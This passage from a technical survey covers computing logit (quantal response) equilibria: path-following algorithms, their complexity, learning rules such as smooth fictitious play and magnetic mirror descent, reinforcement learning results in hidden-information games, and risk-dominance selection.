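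We can estimate where they stopped from the reported probabilities. Let p be the probability of L and q the probability of U. With the smallest whole-number payoffs that give these equilibrium probabilities, player 1's payoff difference has size |8q − 1| and player 2's has size |7p − 2|. The logit conditions then give two separate estimates of λ:

λ = |ln(p/(1 − p))| / |8q − 1| and λ = |ln(q/(1 − q))| / |7p − 2|

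Both estimates are 300 for Cao and Dang's own run and about 314 for Gambit. In the second game, the same calculation with payoff differences of |3p − 2| again gives 300 for their own run, and 559 for Gambit. This close agreement suggests that the errors are simply the distance remaining along the path at those values of λ. At λ = 100,000, the ordinary logit equations would give about 0.285712 for L, slightly closer to 2/7 than the entropy-barrier result.

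It is less clear why Gambit stopped so early. In the first game, the regret at player 1's information set, conditional on play reaching it, was still about 0.0008. That would meet the default tolerance only if the game's payoffs spanned more than 80,000. But play does not reach these information sets in equilibrium, because player 1 starts with a different action. If the stopping rule measured regret over whole strategies, mistakes there would hardly count, and the program could stop while they were still large. A looser tolerance would also let it stop early, and Cao and Dang give no Gambit settings with their results. Users who need accurate probabilities off the equilibrium path can avoid the problem by asking Gambit for the equilibrium at a high λ.

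### Running times and failures

Computing payoffs takes most of the time. Bland and Turocy explain that the Jacobian needs the derivative of each strategy's expected payoff with respect to the probabilities of each other player's strategies, and each derivative is a sum over all combinations of the remaining players' strategies. A game with seven players and 21 strategies each has only 147 unknown probabilities, but its Jacobian needs 18,522 of these derivatives. Each is a sum of about 4 million terms, so computing one Jacobian means summing about 76 billion terms.

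The sequence form greatly reduces this work in trees. Hou and colleagues compared three programs that follow equivalent paths to a normal-form perfect equilibrium. One uses complete plans. The other two use action sequences and differ in whether they write the dilated entropy with ratios. For each setting, they generated 20 games with random payoffs between −10 and 10. They counted a run as failed if it exceeded a time or iteration limit.

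| Players, longest path, actions per set | Dilated entropy: median time, failures | Version without ratios: median time, failures | Complete plans: median time, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 5 moves, 2 actions | 8.1 s, 5% | 8.0 s, 5% | 340.1 s, 5% |
| 3 players, 7 moves, 2 actions | 226.5 s, 10% | 574.1 s, 30% | none, 100% |
| 3 players, 8 moves, 2 actions | 1,753.0 s, 45% | none, 95% | none, 100% |
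| 3 players, 4 moves, 5 actions | none, 70% | none, 80% | none, 100% |
| 4 players, 10 moves, 2 actions | 8.9 s, 5% | 8.6 s, 0% | none, 100% |
| 4 players, 50 moves, 2 actions | 591.4 s, 25% | 740.2 s, 20% | none, 100% |

In the first setting, the program with complete plans has slightly fewer unknowns than the other two, yet it is about 40 times slower. It takes more iterations (a median of 314, against 194 for dilated entropy), but most of the slowdown comes from the time per iteration, which is about 1.1 seconds against 0.04. This fits Bland and Turocy's explanation. The program with complete plans failed on every game in all the other settings.

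A high failure rate can mean that many runs ran out of time, rather than that the program lost the path. The longest successful runs took 1,800.1 seconds, which suggests that each run had a limit of about half an hour. In the three-player games with eight moves, even the fastest successful run of the version without ratios took 1,608 seconds, so many of its failed runs probably reached the limit. But in the four-player games with 20 moves, the median time with dilated entropy was only 49 seconds and a quarter of the runs failed, so some paths must be much harder to follow than others in games of the same size.

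Speed and reliability also depend on the choice of unknowns. The two sequence-form programs follow the same path in theory, but rounding and approximation errors affect their Jacobians differently. In the four-player games, the dilated-entropy program had a lower median time in seven of the eight settings, while the program without ratios failed less often in six.

The stopping values of t in these papers correspond to very different values of the precision λ. Hou and colleagues stop when t is below 10⁻⁴. They set λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1, which is about e⁹⁹⁹⁹ at t = 10⁻⁴. The largest number in double-precision arithmetic is about e⁷⁰⁹, so the entropy weight would round to zero long before the end of the run. In Cao and Dang's method, λ = (1 − t)/t, so the smaller value t = 10⁻⁵ gives λ of only about 100,000.

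Cao and Dang also timed their two versions on sets of ten random trees. Both versions have one unknown per action, but the one that solves directly for w, the variable in exp(1 − 1/w), was faster on average in every set. In two-player games where the players had 43 and 85 information sets, with two actions at each, it averaged 681 seconds and the other version averaged 2,093. In the seven-player games, the averages were 2,226 and 3,785 seconds, but individual runs of the faster version ranged from 10 minutes to more than two hours.

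### Sampling payoffs in large games

The largest simultaneous games have too many payoffs for a program to store. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Savani and colleagues, 2022) proposes ADIDAS, which follows the logit path approximately by sampling. It draws actions from the current strategies, estimates from these samples how much players could gain by deviating, and adjusts the strategies to reduce that gain. As it runs, it gradually lowers the entropy weight.

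Sampling biases the estimated gain from deviating, because that gain depends on a maximum. Suppose both hunters in the stag hunt toss a coin, and a program estimates one hunter's payoffs from a single draw of the other's action. If the draw is Stag, the best payoff appears to be 4, and if it is Hare, 3. The average is 3.5, but the true best payoff is 3. The estimated gain is therefore 1 on average instead of 0.5. ADIDAS includes corrections that reduce this bias, but they do not guarantee convergence. In experiments, it approximated equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each, which have about 1.8 billion outcomes.

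A 2023 paper on stochastic optimisation by Gemp, Marris and Piliouras removed the bias. At a logit equilibrium with entropy weight τ, the quantity vⱼ − τ ln pⱼ is the same for all of a player's actions. Their loss function adds up the squared differences between these quantities and their average. The program estimates each square without bias by multiplying two independent estimates of the difference. When both hunters toss a coin, Stag's payoff is 1 lower than Hare's on average, so the correct square is 1. A single draw gives a difference of either 1 or −3, whose square averages 5. The product of the differences from two independent draws averages (−1)² = 1.

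The loss is zero at every logit equilibrium with the given τ, whichever branch it lies on. The program can also get stuck where the loss is positive but has no downhill direction. Lowering τ step by step helps it stay near the principal branch, but only until the first fold. Beyond a fold, the program can reach low regret without having found the limiting logit equilibrium.

### How hard it is to find the end of a path

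Finding any Nash equilibrium is a different problem from finding the one at the end of a particular path. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) shows how large the difference can be.

The problem End of the Line concerns a network of 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. We are given one point where a line starts and two short programs that compute the next and previous points from any point. The task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. This problem defines the complexity class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class.

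Other End of This Line is the problem of finding the end of the line that begins at the known point. We can easily check that a proposed point is the end of some line, but there is no obvious short proof that it is the end of the right one. The problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

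Goldberg and colleagues construct two-player games in which the linear tracing procedure must follow such a line. Finding the equilibrium it selects is therefore PSPACE-complete, even when the starting game comes from a prior, as in Harsanyi and Selten's theory. They prove the same result for several other methods, including the Herings–Peeters homotopy and the Lemke–Howson algorithm. They also construct homotopies for general fixed-point problems whose paths reverse direction exponentially many times.

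The logit path is not one of the cases they list. Cao and Dang write that the result extends to Turocy's method and to their own, but they give no proof, so PSPACE-completeness for the logit path is still a conjecture. It is plausible, and Goldberg and colleagues suggest that PSPACE-completeness may be a general principle for homotopy methods, but a hardness result for some homotopies does not automatically apply to others. A proof would need a family of games in which the logit path itself follows such a line, and it would have to deal with the smooth responses at every finite λ.

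### Zero-sum trees and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Two-player zero-sum games are much easier, because a linear programme finds an equilibrium without following a path. Player 1 chooses a realisation plan to maximise the payoff that player 2 cannot prevent. For each information set I of player 2, let V(I) be the part of player 1's payoff that comes from I and everything after it. The programme maximises the total value at the start of the tree, subject to

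V(I) ≤ g(I, a) + Σ_J V(J)

for every action a at I. Here g(I, a) is player 1's expected payoff from outcomes in which a is player 2's last move, and J runs over player 2's information sets directly after a. This is the earlier recursion for logit responses, with the worst case for player 1 in place of the log-sum-exp. Since g is linear in player 1's weights, all the constraints are linear, and there is one for each of player 2's action sequences.

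Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming have existed for decades, but their bounds on the number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the payoffs had. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm found by AI, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The number of arithmetic steps needed to solve a zero-sum tree is therefore now bounded by a polynomial in the size of the tree alone.

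If there are several equilibria, the linear programme may return a different one from the logit path. In a zero-sum game, the normal-form logit path leads to the equilibrium with the largest total dilated entropy. Each player's set of optimal plans does not depend on which optimal plan the other uses, so a program can find this equilibrium by maximising each player's dilated entropy over their own set. Both maximisation problems are concave, so the PSPACE-completeness results are no obstacle here.

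Some other hardness results relied on an assumption that has since been refuted. In *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-Time Breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015) showed that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff in a two-player game with n strategies per player takes about n^(log n) steps if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. AI refuted it in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The refutation does not provide a faster algorithm for approximate equilibria, but it removes this reason to think that none exists.

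Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved a similar lower bound for finding any approximate equilibrium, but he assumed that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. One can write End of the Line as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough 3-SAT algorithm would refute this assumption too. An algorithm only slightly faster than exponential would not refute it, because the assumption ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent. The PPAD- and PSPACE-completeness results use neither assumption.

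## Learning rules that settle at a logit equilibrium

A program that traces the logit path needs every player's payoffs. Players who repeat a game can instead approach a logit equilibrium by adjusting to what they observe, with the entropy weight τ held fixed. Some regret usually remains at that equilibrium, so reaching a Nash equilibrium takes a further step.

### Smooth fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the others' past choices. In smooth fictitious play, the player chooses a logit response to that average instead. After t rounds, a new choice moves the average by a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the gap between them. If we measure time as s = ln t, the expected motion is approximately

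dσᵢ/ds = Lᵢ(σ) − σᵢ

where σᵢ is player i's average play and Lᵢ(σ) is the player's logit response to the others. These equations are the logit dynamics. Their rest points satisfy σᵢ = Lᵢ(σ) for every player, which is the definition of a logit equilibrium.

Actual choices are random, so the averages fluctuate around this motion, but each new round changes the averages less. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (2022) uses this argument to derive convergence in some stochastic games from the behaviour of the differential equation.

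In a two-player zero-sum game, smooth fictitious play converges from any starting point. The proof uses each player's shortfall, which is the amount by which a logit response would raise their payoff plus entropy bonus. Moving towards the logit response reduces a player's own shortfall at a rate at least equal to its size. Each player's move also changes the other's shortfall, but these effects cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. The total shortfall V therefore satisfies dV/ds ≤ −V, so it falls at least as fast as 1/t. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes a similar proof by Harris for ordinary best responses.

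The logit dynamics also settle in potential games, where a single function P changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Under these dynamics, P plus τ times the players' total entropy keeps rising until play reaches a logit equilibrium. The stag hunt is a potential game, but at λ = 5 it has three logit equilibria. Hunters who start by expecting Stag with probability 0.9 end near a probability of 0.992, on the branch that the path from uniform play never reaches.

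*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists four classes of games for which Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence: zero-sum games, potential games, games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, and supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others.

In zero-sum games, smooth fictitious play settles at the logit equilibrium because that equilibrium is unique. Ordinary fictitious play approaches the set of Nash equilibria, but *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some games it never settles at any one of them, however the players break ties.

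### A game in which play cycles

Ordinary fictitious play can cycle outside these classes. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* cites examples by Shapley, with two players and three strategies each, and by Jordan, with three players and two strategies each.

A three-player version of matching pennies shows that logit responses don't always prevent cycling. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, player 2 earns 1 for matching player 3, and player 3 earns 1 for not matching player 1. All other payoffs are 0. Uniform play is the only logit equilibrium at every λ, so the logit path is a straight line to the only Nash equilibrium.

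Near uniform play, a small deviation by one player changes the response of the player who watches them by λ/2 times as much. The deviations evolve like exp(ks), where k is −1 − λ/2 or

k = −1 + λ/4 ± i√3λ/4

The real part is positive when λ exceeds 4, so the equilibrium repels play that starts nearby, and from almost every start play circles around it. At λ = 8, each cycle near the equilibrium takes about six times as many rounds as the one before. Predictor-corrector tracing would easily find the equilibrium of this game, but these learners never reach it.

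### What the entropy term adds in zero-sum games

Let mᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − τ ln σᵢ(a) be the marginal value of action a to player i, leaving out a constant. Take a second fully mixed profile σ′ with marginal values mᵢ′(a). In a two-player zero-sum game,

Σᵢ Σₐ (σᵢ(a) − σᵢ′(a))(mᵢ(a) − mᵢ′(a)) = −τK

where K adds up the relative entropies between the players' strategies in the two profiles, in both directions. The payoffs drop out because they appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

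At a logit equilibrium, all of a player's actions have the same marginal value. If both profiles were logit equilibria, the left-hand side would be zero, so K would be zero and the profiles would be identical. This gives another proof that the logit equilibrium is unique at every λ.

K is also at least the sum, over the players, of (Σₐ |σᵢ(a) − σᵢ′(a)|)². A problem with such a lower bound is strongly monotone. The entropy term then pulls play back towards equilibrium with a strength that grows with the distance from it. Without entropy, τ is zero and this pull disappears.

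### Circles and spirals in matching pennies

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an unequal version of matching pennies. Two players each choose A or B. Player 1 receives 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and −1 if they differ, and player 2 receives the negative of this. Players 1 and 2 choose A with probabilities p and q respectively. The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = 11/13 ≈ 0.846.

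Suppose each player continuously raises the log odds of A in proportion to its current payoff advantage:

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 13q − 11

d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = 11 − 13p

As play moves, the relative entropy of the equilibrium to the current profile changes at the rate

13(p − 11/13)(q − 11/13) − 13(q − 11/13)(p − 11/13) = 0

By this measure, play therefore stays at a constant distance from equilibrium and circles around it forever. Perolat and colleagues similarly prove that play keeps returning close to where it started in two-player zero-sum game trees with a fully mixed equilibrium.

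Adding an entropy bonus subtracts τ ln(p/(1 − p)) from the first equation and τ ln(q/(1 − q)) from the second. The relative entropy of the logit equilibrium to the current profile then falls at least as fast as exp(−τt), so the circles become inward spirals.

Computers take finite steps, which makes the unregularised case worse. Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With a step size of 0.1, play near the Nash equilibrium moves about 1.4% further from it at each step.

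The average of the circling strategies converges to equilibrium, and many older algorithms rely on this. But averaging is awkward when a neural network represents the strategy, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their strategies.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Let v(a) be the current payoff of action a, π the player's current strategy and r a reference distribution, which they call the magnet. The next strategy maximises

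Σₐ p(a)v(a) − τ Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/r(a)) − (1/η) Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/π(a))

The last term penalises large changes, and η is the step size. At the maximum, all actions have the same marginal value, so

v(a) − τ ln(p(a)/r(a)) − (1/η) ln(p(a)/π(a))

is the same for every a. Multiplying by η and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ [π(a) r(a)^(ητ) exp(ηv(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

where ∝ means that the player rescales the results to sum to 1. If the strategy stops changing, p = π and the formula reduces to p(a) ∝ r(a) exp(v(a)/τ), the logit formula with a reference distribution.

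In matching pennies with η = 0.1, τ = 1 and uniform starting and reference profiles, player 1's payoff from B is initially 4.5 higher than from A. The log odds of A fall to −0.45/1.1 ≈ −0.41, so the probability of A, p, falls to 0.40, further from its equilibrium value. Player 2 raises q to 0.60, which makes A more attractive to player 1, and play begins to spiral towards the logit equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks by about 7.6% per step.

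Sokota and colleagues prove convergence in two-player zero-sum games when both players update simultaneously using exact payoffs and

η ≤ τ/L²

where L is the largest absolute payoff. Each step then divides the relative entropy of the solution to the current profile by at least 1 + ητ. The players respond to each other's previous strategies, which are slightly out of date, and the limit on η keeps the resulting error smaller than the pull from the entropy term.

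In a tree, the updates apply to sequence weights, with dilated entropy in place of ordinary entropy. Sokota and colleagues use the same limit on the step size η and take L from the sequence-form payoff matrix, but this can allow steps that are too large. Suppose chance deals one of ten equally likely cards that only player 1 sees, and the players then play matching pennies for a payoff of 1 or −1, whatever the card. Each payoff in the matrix is multiplied by the card's probability, so L = 0.1, and with τ = 0.01 the limit is η = 1. At that step size, small deviations from uniform play grow by almost 4% per step. They shrink only if η is below about 0.2. The general theorem still holds, but it assumes a minimum curvature that dilated entropy does not always have, so the limit for trees needs an extra factor.

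### Tests on small trees

Sokota and colleagues tested the algorithm on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a dice game and a 2×2 board game with hidden moves. Updates on sequence weights converged geometrically to the normal-form logit equilibrium in all four. Gambit could not compute the equilibria of the two largest games, which have between 8,000 and 10,000 decision points, so Sokota and colleagues instead measured how much players could still gain in the regularised game.

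They also applied the update separately at each information set, using payoffs conditional on reaching it, which makes the rest points agent logit equilibria. No theorem guarantees that this version converges, but it did in all four games at every entropy weight they tried. Progress was uneven from step to step but roughly geometric over long periods.

### Two routes to a Nash equilibrium

Players can remove the remaining regret by gradually lowering τ, so that play approximately follows the logit path. Alternatively, they can keep τ fixed, learn until play settles, make the result the new reference profile and repeat. Perolat and colleagues prove that this second method converges to a Nash equilibrium if every Nash equilibrium of the game is fully mixed, and they conjecture that this condition is unnecessary.

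The next table compares exact solutions for the unequal matching pennies game. Exploitability is half the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses.

| Method | p | q | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.25 |
| Lower weight, τ = 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 1.59 |
| Lower weight, τ = 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.227 |
| Lower weight, τ = 0.1 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
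| Lower weight, τ = 0.01 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.003 |
| Moving reference, τ = 1, round 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.227 |
| Round 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.080 |
| Round 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.211 |
| Round 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.165 |
| Round 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.084 |
| Round 10 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.003 |

With a uniform reference, the logit condition requires a payoff difference of τ times the log odds, so the error shrinks only in proportion to τ. With a moving reference, the log odds carry over from one round to the next, so the payoff difference can go to zero while τ stays at 1. Near the equilibrium, each round roughly halves the distance to it. Exploitability rises in round 3 because play spirals inward, but the relative entropy of the equilibrium to the current profile falls in every round.

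A low entropy weight also slows learning. At the largest step size that the theorem allows, the relative entropy takes about L²/τ² steps to fall by a factor of e. Here L = 10, so that is 100 steps at τ = 1 and a million at τ = 0.01. The bound is conservative, but even with the best fixed step size, the convergence rate near equilibrium is proportional to τ² when τ is small.

If there are several Nash equilibria, the two methods can reach different ones. Suppose player 2 can choose a safe action, which gives both players 0, or a risky one, in which player 2 loses 3 to player 1 if player 1 chooses A and 2 if player 1 chooses B. Player 2 should play safe, and then A and B are equally good for player 1. Lowering τ leads player 1 to choose A with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium with the most entropy. With a moving reference and τ = 1, player 1 keeps a slight preference for A from the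 early rounds and ends up choosing it with probability 0.520.

In the tests on small trees, Sokota and colleagues compared both methods with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for zero-sum trees that reduces regret separately at each information set and averages the strategies over time. Both were competitive with CFR, although the improved CFR+ did best. They moved the reference a little after every update instead of waiting for play to settle, and found that this could converge much faster than lowering τ.

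Perolat and colleagues trained neural networks on Leduc poker. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.05 gave an exploitability of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the best published result of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). With lower final weights, training sometimes diverged.

### Policy gradients in larger games

A policy gradient method trains a neural network to choose more often the actions that led to better results. Common versions such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limit the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus, so they closely resemble magnetic mirror descent. This resemblance suggests that they could work in zero-sum games with hidden information, where many researchers thought cycling would make them fail.

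Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven algorithms on five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets each. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each game, running each combination three times for 10 million steps. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each, which brought the total to 7,000 runs. They computed exploitability exactly.

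The three general policy gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, performed best and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD, a moving-reference method based on work by Perolat and colleagues, sometimes matched them but were usually worse. PSRO, which repeatedly trains best responses to mixtures of earlier strategies, and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, mostly performed far worse.

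Low entropy bonuses probably explain much of PPO's poor reputation. The best average results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. These coefficients are not directly comparable to τ, because the programs rescale their payoff estimates during training. Sokota and colleagues also tested PPO with one library's default settings, including an entropy coefficient of 0, and it did worse than random play.

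The next table gives results for two of the games, in which a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response always wins.

| Method | Source | 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | Sokota and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, default settings | Sokota and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP | Sokota and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.78 |
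| Magnetic mirror descent | Sokota and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | Rudolph and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Fictitious play, no neural network | Rudolph and colleagues | 0.193 | 0.102 |
| Discounted CFR, no neural network | Rudolph and colleagues | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

Sokota and colleagues estimated exploitability by training an opponent for 10 million steps. A perfect opponent might do better, so the true exploitability could be higher. Discounted CFR is far more accurate than any of the neural methods, but it stores a strategy for every information set, which is impossible in the largest games.

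### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DeepMind's program DeepNash learned to play it using R-NaD, without searching ahead, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). DeepNash won 84% of its games against top human players, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind’s New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in ‘Stratego’*, and ranked third on the Gravon games platform.

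A newer program, Ataraxos, is the first to play Stratego at a superhuman level. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that it needed orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier efforts. Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it combines self-play with search during the game and uses a second neural network to estimate the identities of hidden pieces. The program's success therefore doesn't show how much the learning rule contributed.

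A win record does not measure exploitability either, because an opponent may fail to find a program's weaknesses. The match against Niemeijer was a harder test of this than most. According to the Ataraxos game archive, the program played a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses over the 20 games.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a plain policy gradient method to train a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. Averaging could help by damping cycles, but it also smooths out ordinary training noise, so this result alone does not show that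 cycling was the problem.

### Outside zero-sum games

Some of these guarantees extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Perolat and colleagues prove that regularised learning converges in monotone games, which include many-player games whose payoffs are sums of two-player zero-sum games. In any finite game, learning also converges if the entropy weight is large enough to make the logit response map a contraction, but it can fail to converge at lower weights.

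Keeping τ high and moving the reference does not avoid this problem. In three-player matching pennies with τ = 1, learning with a fixed reference converges because λ is well below 4. But if the reference profile is slightly away from uniform play, the next round's solution is typically further away, by about 15% per round on average. The solutions therefore spiral outward, even though the players solve every round exactly. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same procedure spirals inward.

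## What the path justifies about the equilibrium it reaches

People can use the logit path to support four claims: that a Nash equilibrium exists, that points on the path approximate one, that the equilibrium at the end is the most reasonable of several, and that real players reach it. Mathematics alone supports the first two, but the other two also depend on assumptions about how people behave.

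### Existence and approximation

The smooth paths described earlier provide a proof, without Brouwer's theorem, that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. But the proof works from almost every starting profile, and different profiles can lead to different equilibria, so it gives no reason to prefer the one reached from uniform play.

The regret bound also shows that points far along the path are approximate equilibria, but only in terms of payoffs. Suppose one action has a payoff of 0.001 and another has a payoff of 0. At λ = 100, a logit player chooses the better action with probability 0.525. The regret is less than 0.0005, yet the player is far from the only optimal strategy of always choosing the better action. The probability does not reach 0.99 until λ is about 4,600.

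Low regret doesn't show where the path will end either. In the entry game with trembles, a program that stopped as soon as regret was low would report the equilibrium that rests on an empty threat, because the path turns back towards the credible equilibrium only later.

### The argument for selecting the limit

In their 1995 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the path selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. To treat that equilibrium as a prediction, we need an argument like this:

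1. Players make errors, and they correctly anticipate how often others make them.
2. The errors follow the logit formula.
3. All players have the same precision.
4. Precision starts near zero and rises smoothly as players gain experience.
5. Experienced players will therefore be close to the limiting logit equilibrium.

Logit equilibrium assumes that players make errors and that they know how often others do. The second assumption is less plausible, especially in a game they play only once. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* drops it. Players in this model reason about what others believe, what others think they believe, and so on, and can be surprised by what others do. The paper compares the model with Nash equilibrium and logit equilibrium on data from 37 matrix games that people played once.

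A defender can reasonably reply that the argument is about experienced players, who have had time to correct their beliefs. But then the argument gives no prediction for unfamiliar games.

### Can any behaviour contradict the theory?

Without restrictions on the errors, quantal response equilibrium can match any fully mixed profile. Haile and colleagues proved that this remains true if the errors must either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action. Imposing both requirements rules out some profiles.

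Their construction for errors with the same distribution derives one action's error from the other's. Suppose the worse of two actions pays 1 and the better one pays 2. The better action's error is uniform between −6 and 6. The worse action's error is that error plus 1.2, minus 12 if the sum is above 6, so it is also uniform between −6 and 6. In 90% of cases the worse action's error is larger by 1.2, which outweighs the payoff difference of 1, so the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

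A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for the theory unless the errors were restricted beforehand. Logit with a common λ restricts them strongly. If two players have three actions each, a profile has four free probabilities, but the logit equilibria form only curves in that four-dimensional space. Most profiles are not on these curves, so data can contradict the theory.

Haile and colleagues point out that the restriction is much weaker in symmetric games with two actions, because one parameter then has to explain only one probability. It still rules out some behaviour. In the stag hunt, for example, the probability of Stag in a logit equilibrium cannot lie in the interval (1/2, 3/4].

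### Does the error have to be logit?

Logit can be tested, which does not make it the right formula, but many predictions don't depend on the exact formula. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replaced logit with general conditions, including that players are more likely to choose better actions and that raising an action's payoff makes them more likely to choose it.

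*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) adds three conditions: players with the same number of actions respond in the same way, only payoff differences matter, and the names of actions are irrelevant. When each player has two actions, the player with the larger difference in expected payoffs must then choose the better action more often. For example, a player choosing between expected payoffs of 5 and 2 must make fewer errors than one choosing between 3 and 1. In almost every game with two players and two actions each, this comparison alone excludes at least three-eighths of all possible profiles.

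The path doesn't require logit either. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, shows that each rule in a wide class of smooth response rules gives a single path from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium in almost every game. Different rules could still lead to different equilibria.

### Risk dominance

These paths often, but not always, select risk-dominant equilibria. In a coordination game with two players and two actions each, Harsanyi and Selten call a pure equilibrium risk-dominant if the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger there than at the other pure equilibrium. In the stag hunt, each hunter would lose 1 by leaving the Stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the Hare equilibrium. The products are 1 and 9, so Hare is risk-dominant, and the logit path leads there.

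Turocy concluded in 2005 that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in all games of this size, for any quantal response rule with a monotonicity property. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, found that the proof mistakenly used a stronger condition than risk dominance. The result holds for symmetric coordination games, but Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, confirm that the path can lead to the other equilibrium in asymmetric games.

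The following game shows how this happens. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | 7, 14 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | 0, 0 | 13, 6 |

The products of losses are 7 × 14 = 98 for X and 13 × 6 = 78 for Y, so X is risk-dominant. The logit path also leads to X.

Dividing all of player 2's payoffs by 4 does not change any best response or Nash equilibrium, and X is still risk-dominant, with products of 24.5 and 19.5. But the logit path now leads to Y. Against uniform play, player 1 prefers Y by 3, while player 2 prefers X by 1 instead of 4. Player 1 therefore moves towards Y faster than player 2 moves towards X. Near λ = 0.28, player 1's probability of X falls to 0.3, which makes player 2 indifferent. After that, both move towards Y. With the original payoffs, the players choose X with probabilities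 of about 0.85 and 0.96 at the same λ.

Zhang's thesis gives a condition under which this cannot happen. The path leads to X if X is risk-dominant and the two players' payoff gains from playing X instead of Y, against uniform play, have a positive sum. In the original game the sum is −3 + 4 = 1, but after the division it is −3 + 1 = −2. Friedman and Mauersberger obtain the same condition by a different method and show that it holds for every response rule that meets their symmetry conditions. When risk dominance and the sign of the sum favour different actions, the result can depend on the rule.

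For the logarithmic barrier, Zhang and Hofbauer found an exact rule. The path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the players' losses. In the example, it leads to X with the original payoffs, where the sums are about 6.39 for X and 6.05 for Y, and to Y after the division, where they are about 4.52 for X and 4.83 for Y.

The square-root rule is also a good approximation for logit. Suppose player 2 receives 3.5 from X and 1.5 from Y, and player 1 receives 20 − z from X and z from Y. Risk dominance favours X whenever z is below 14. By Zhang's calculations, the logit path leads to X only when z is below about 12.01. The corresponding limit for the barrier, given by the square-root rule, is about 12.03. Zhang compared six response rules and found that they gave almost the same limit.

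The exact form of the errors therefore matters little in simultaneous games of this size, but it can matter more in game trees, as in the entry game, where noise over plans and noise at each move lead to different equilibria.

### One precision for everyone

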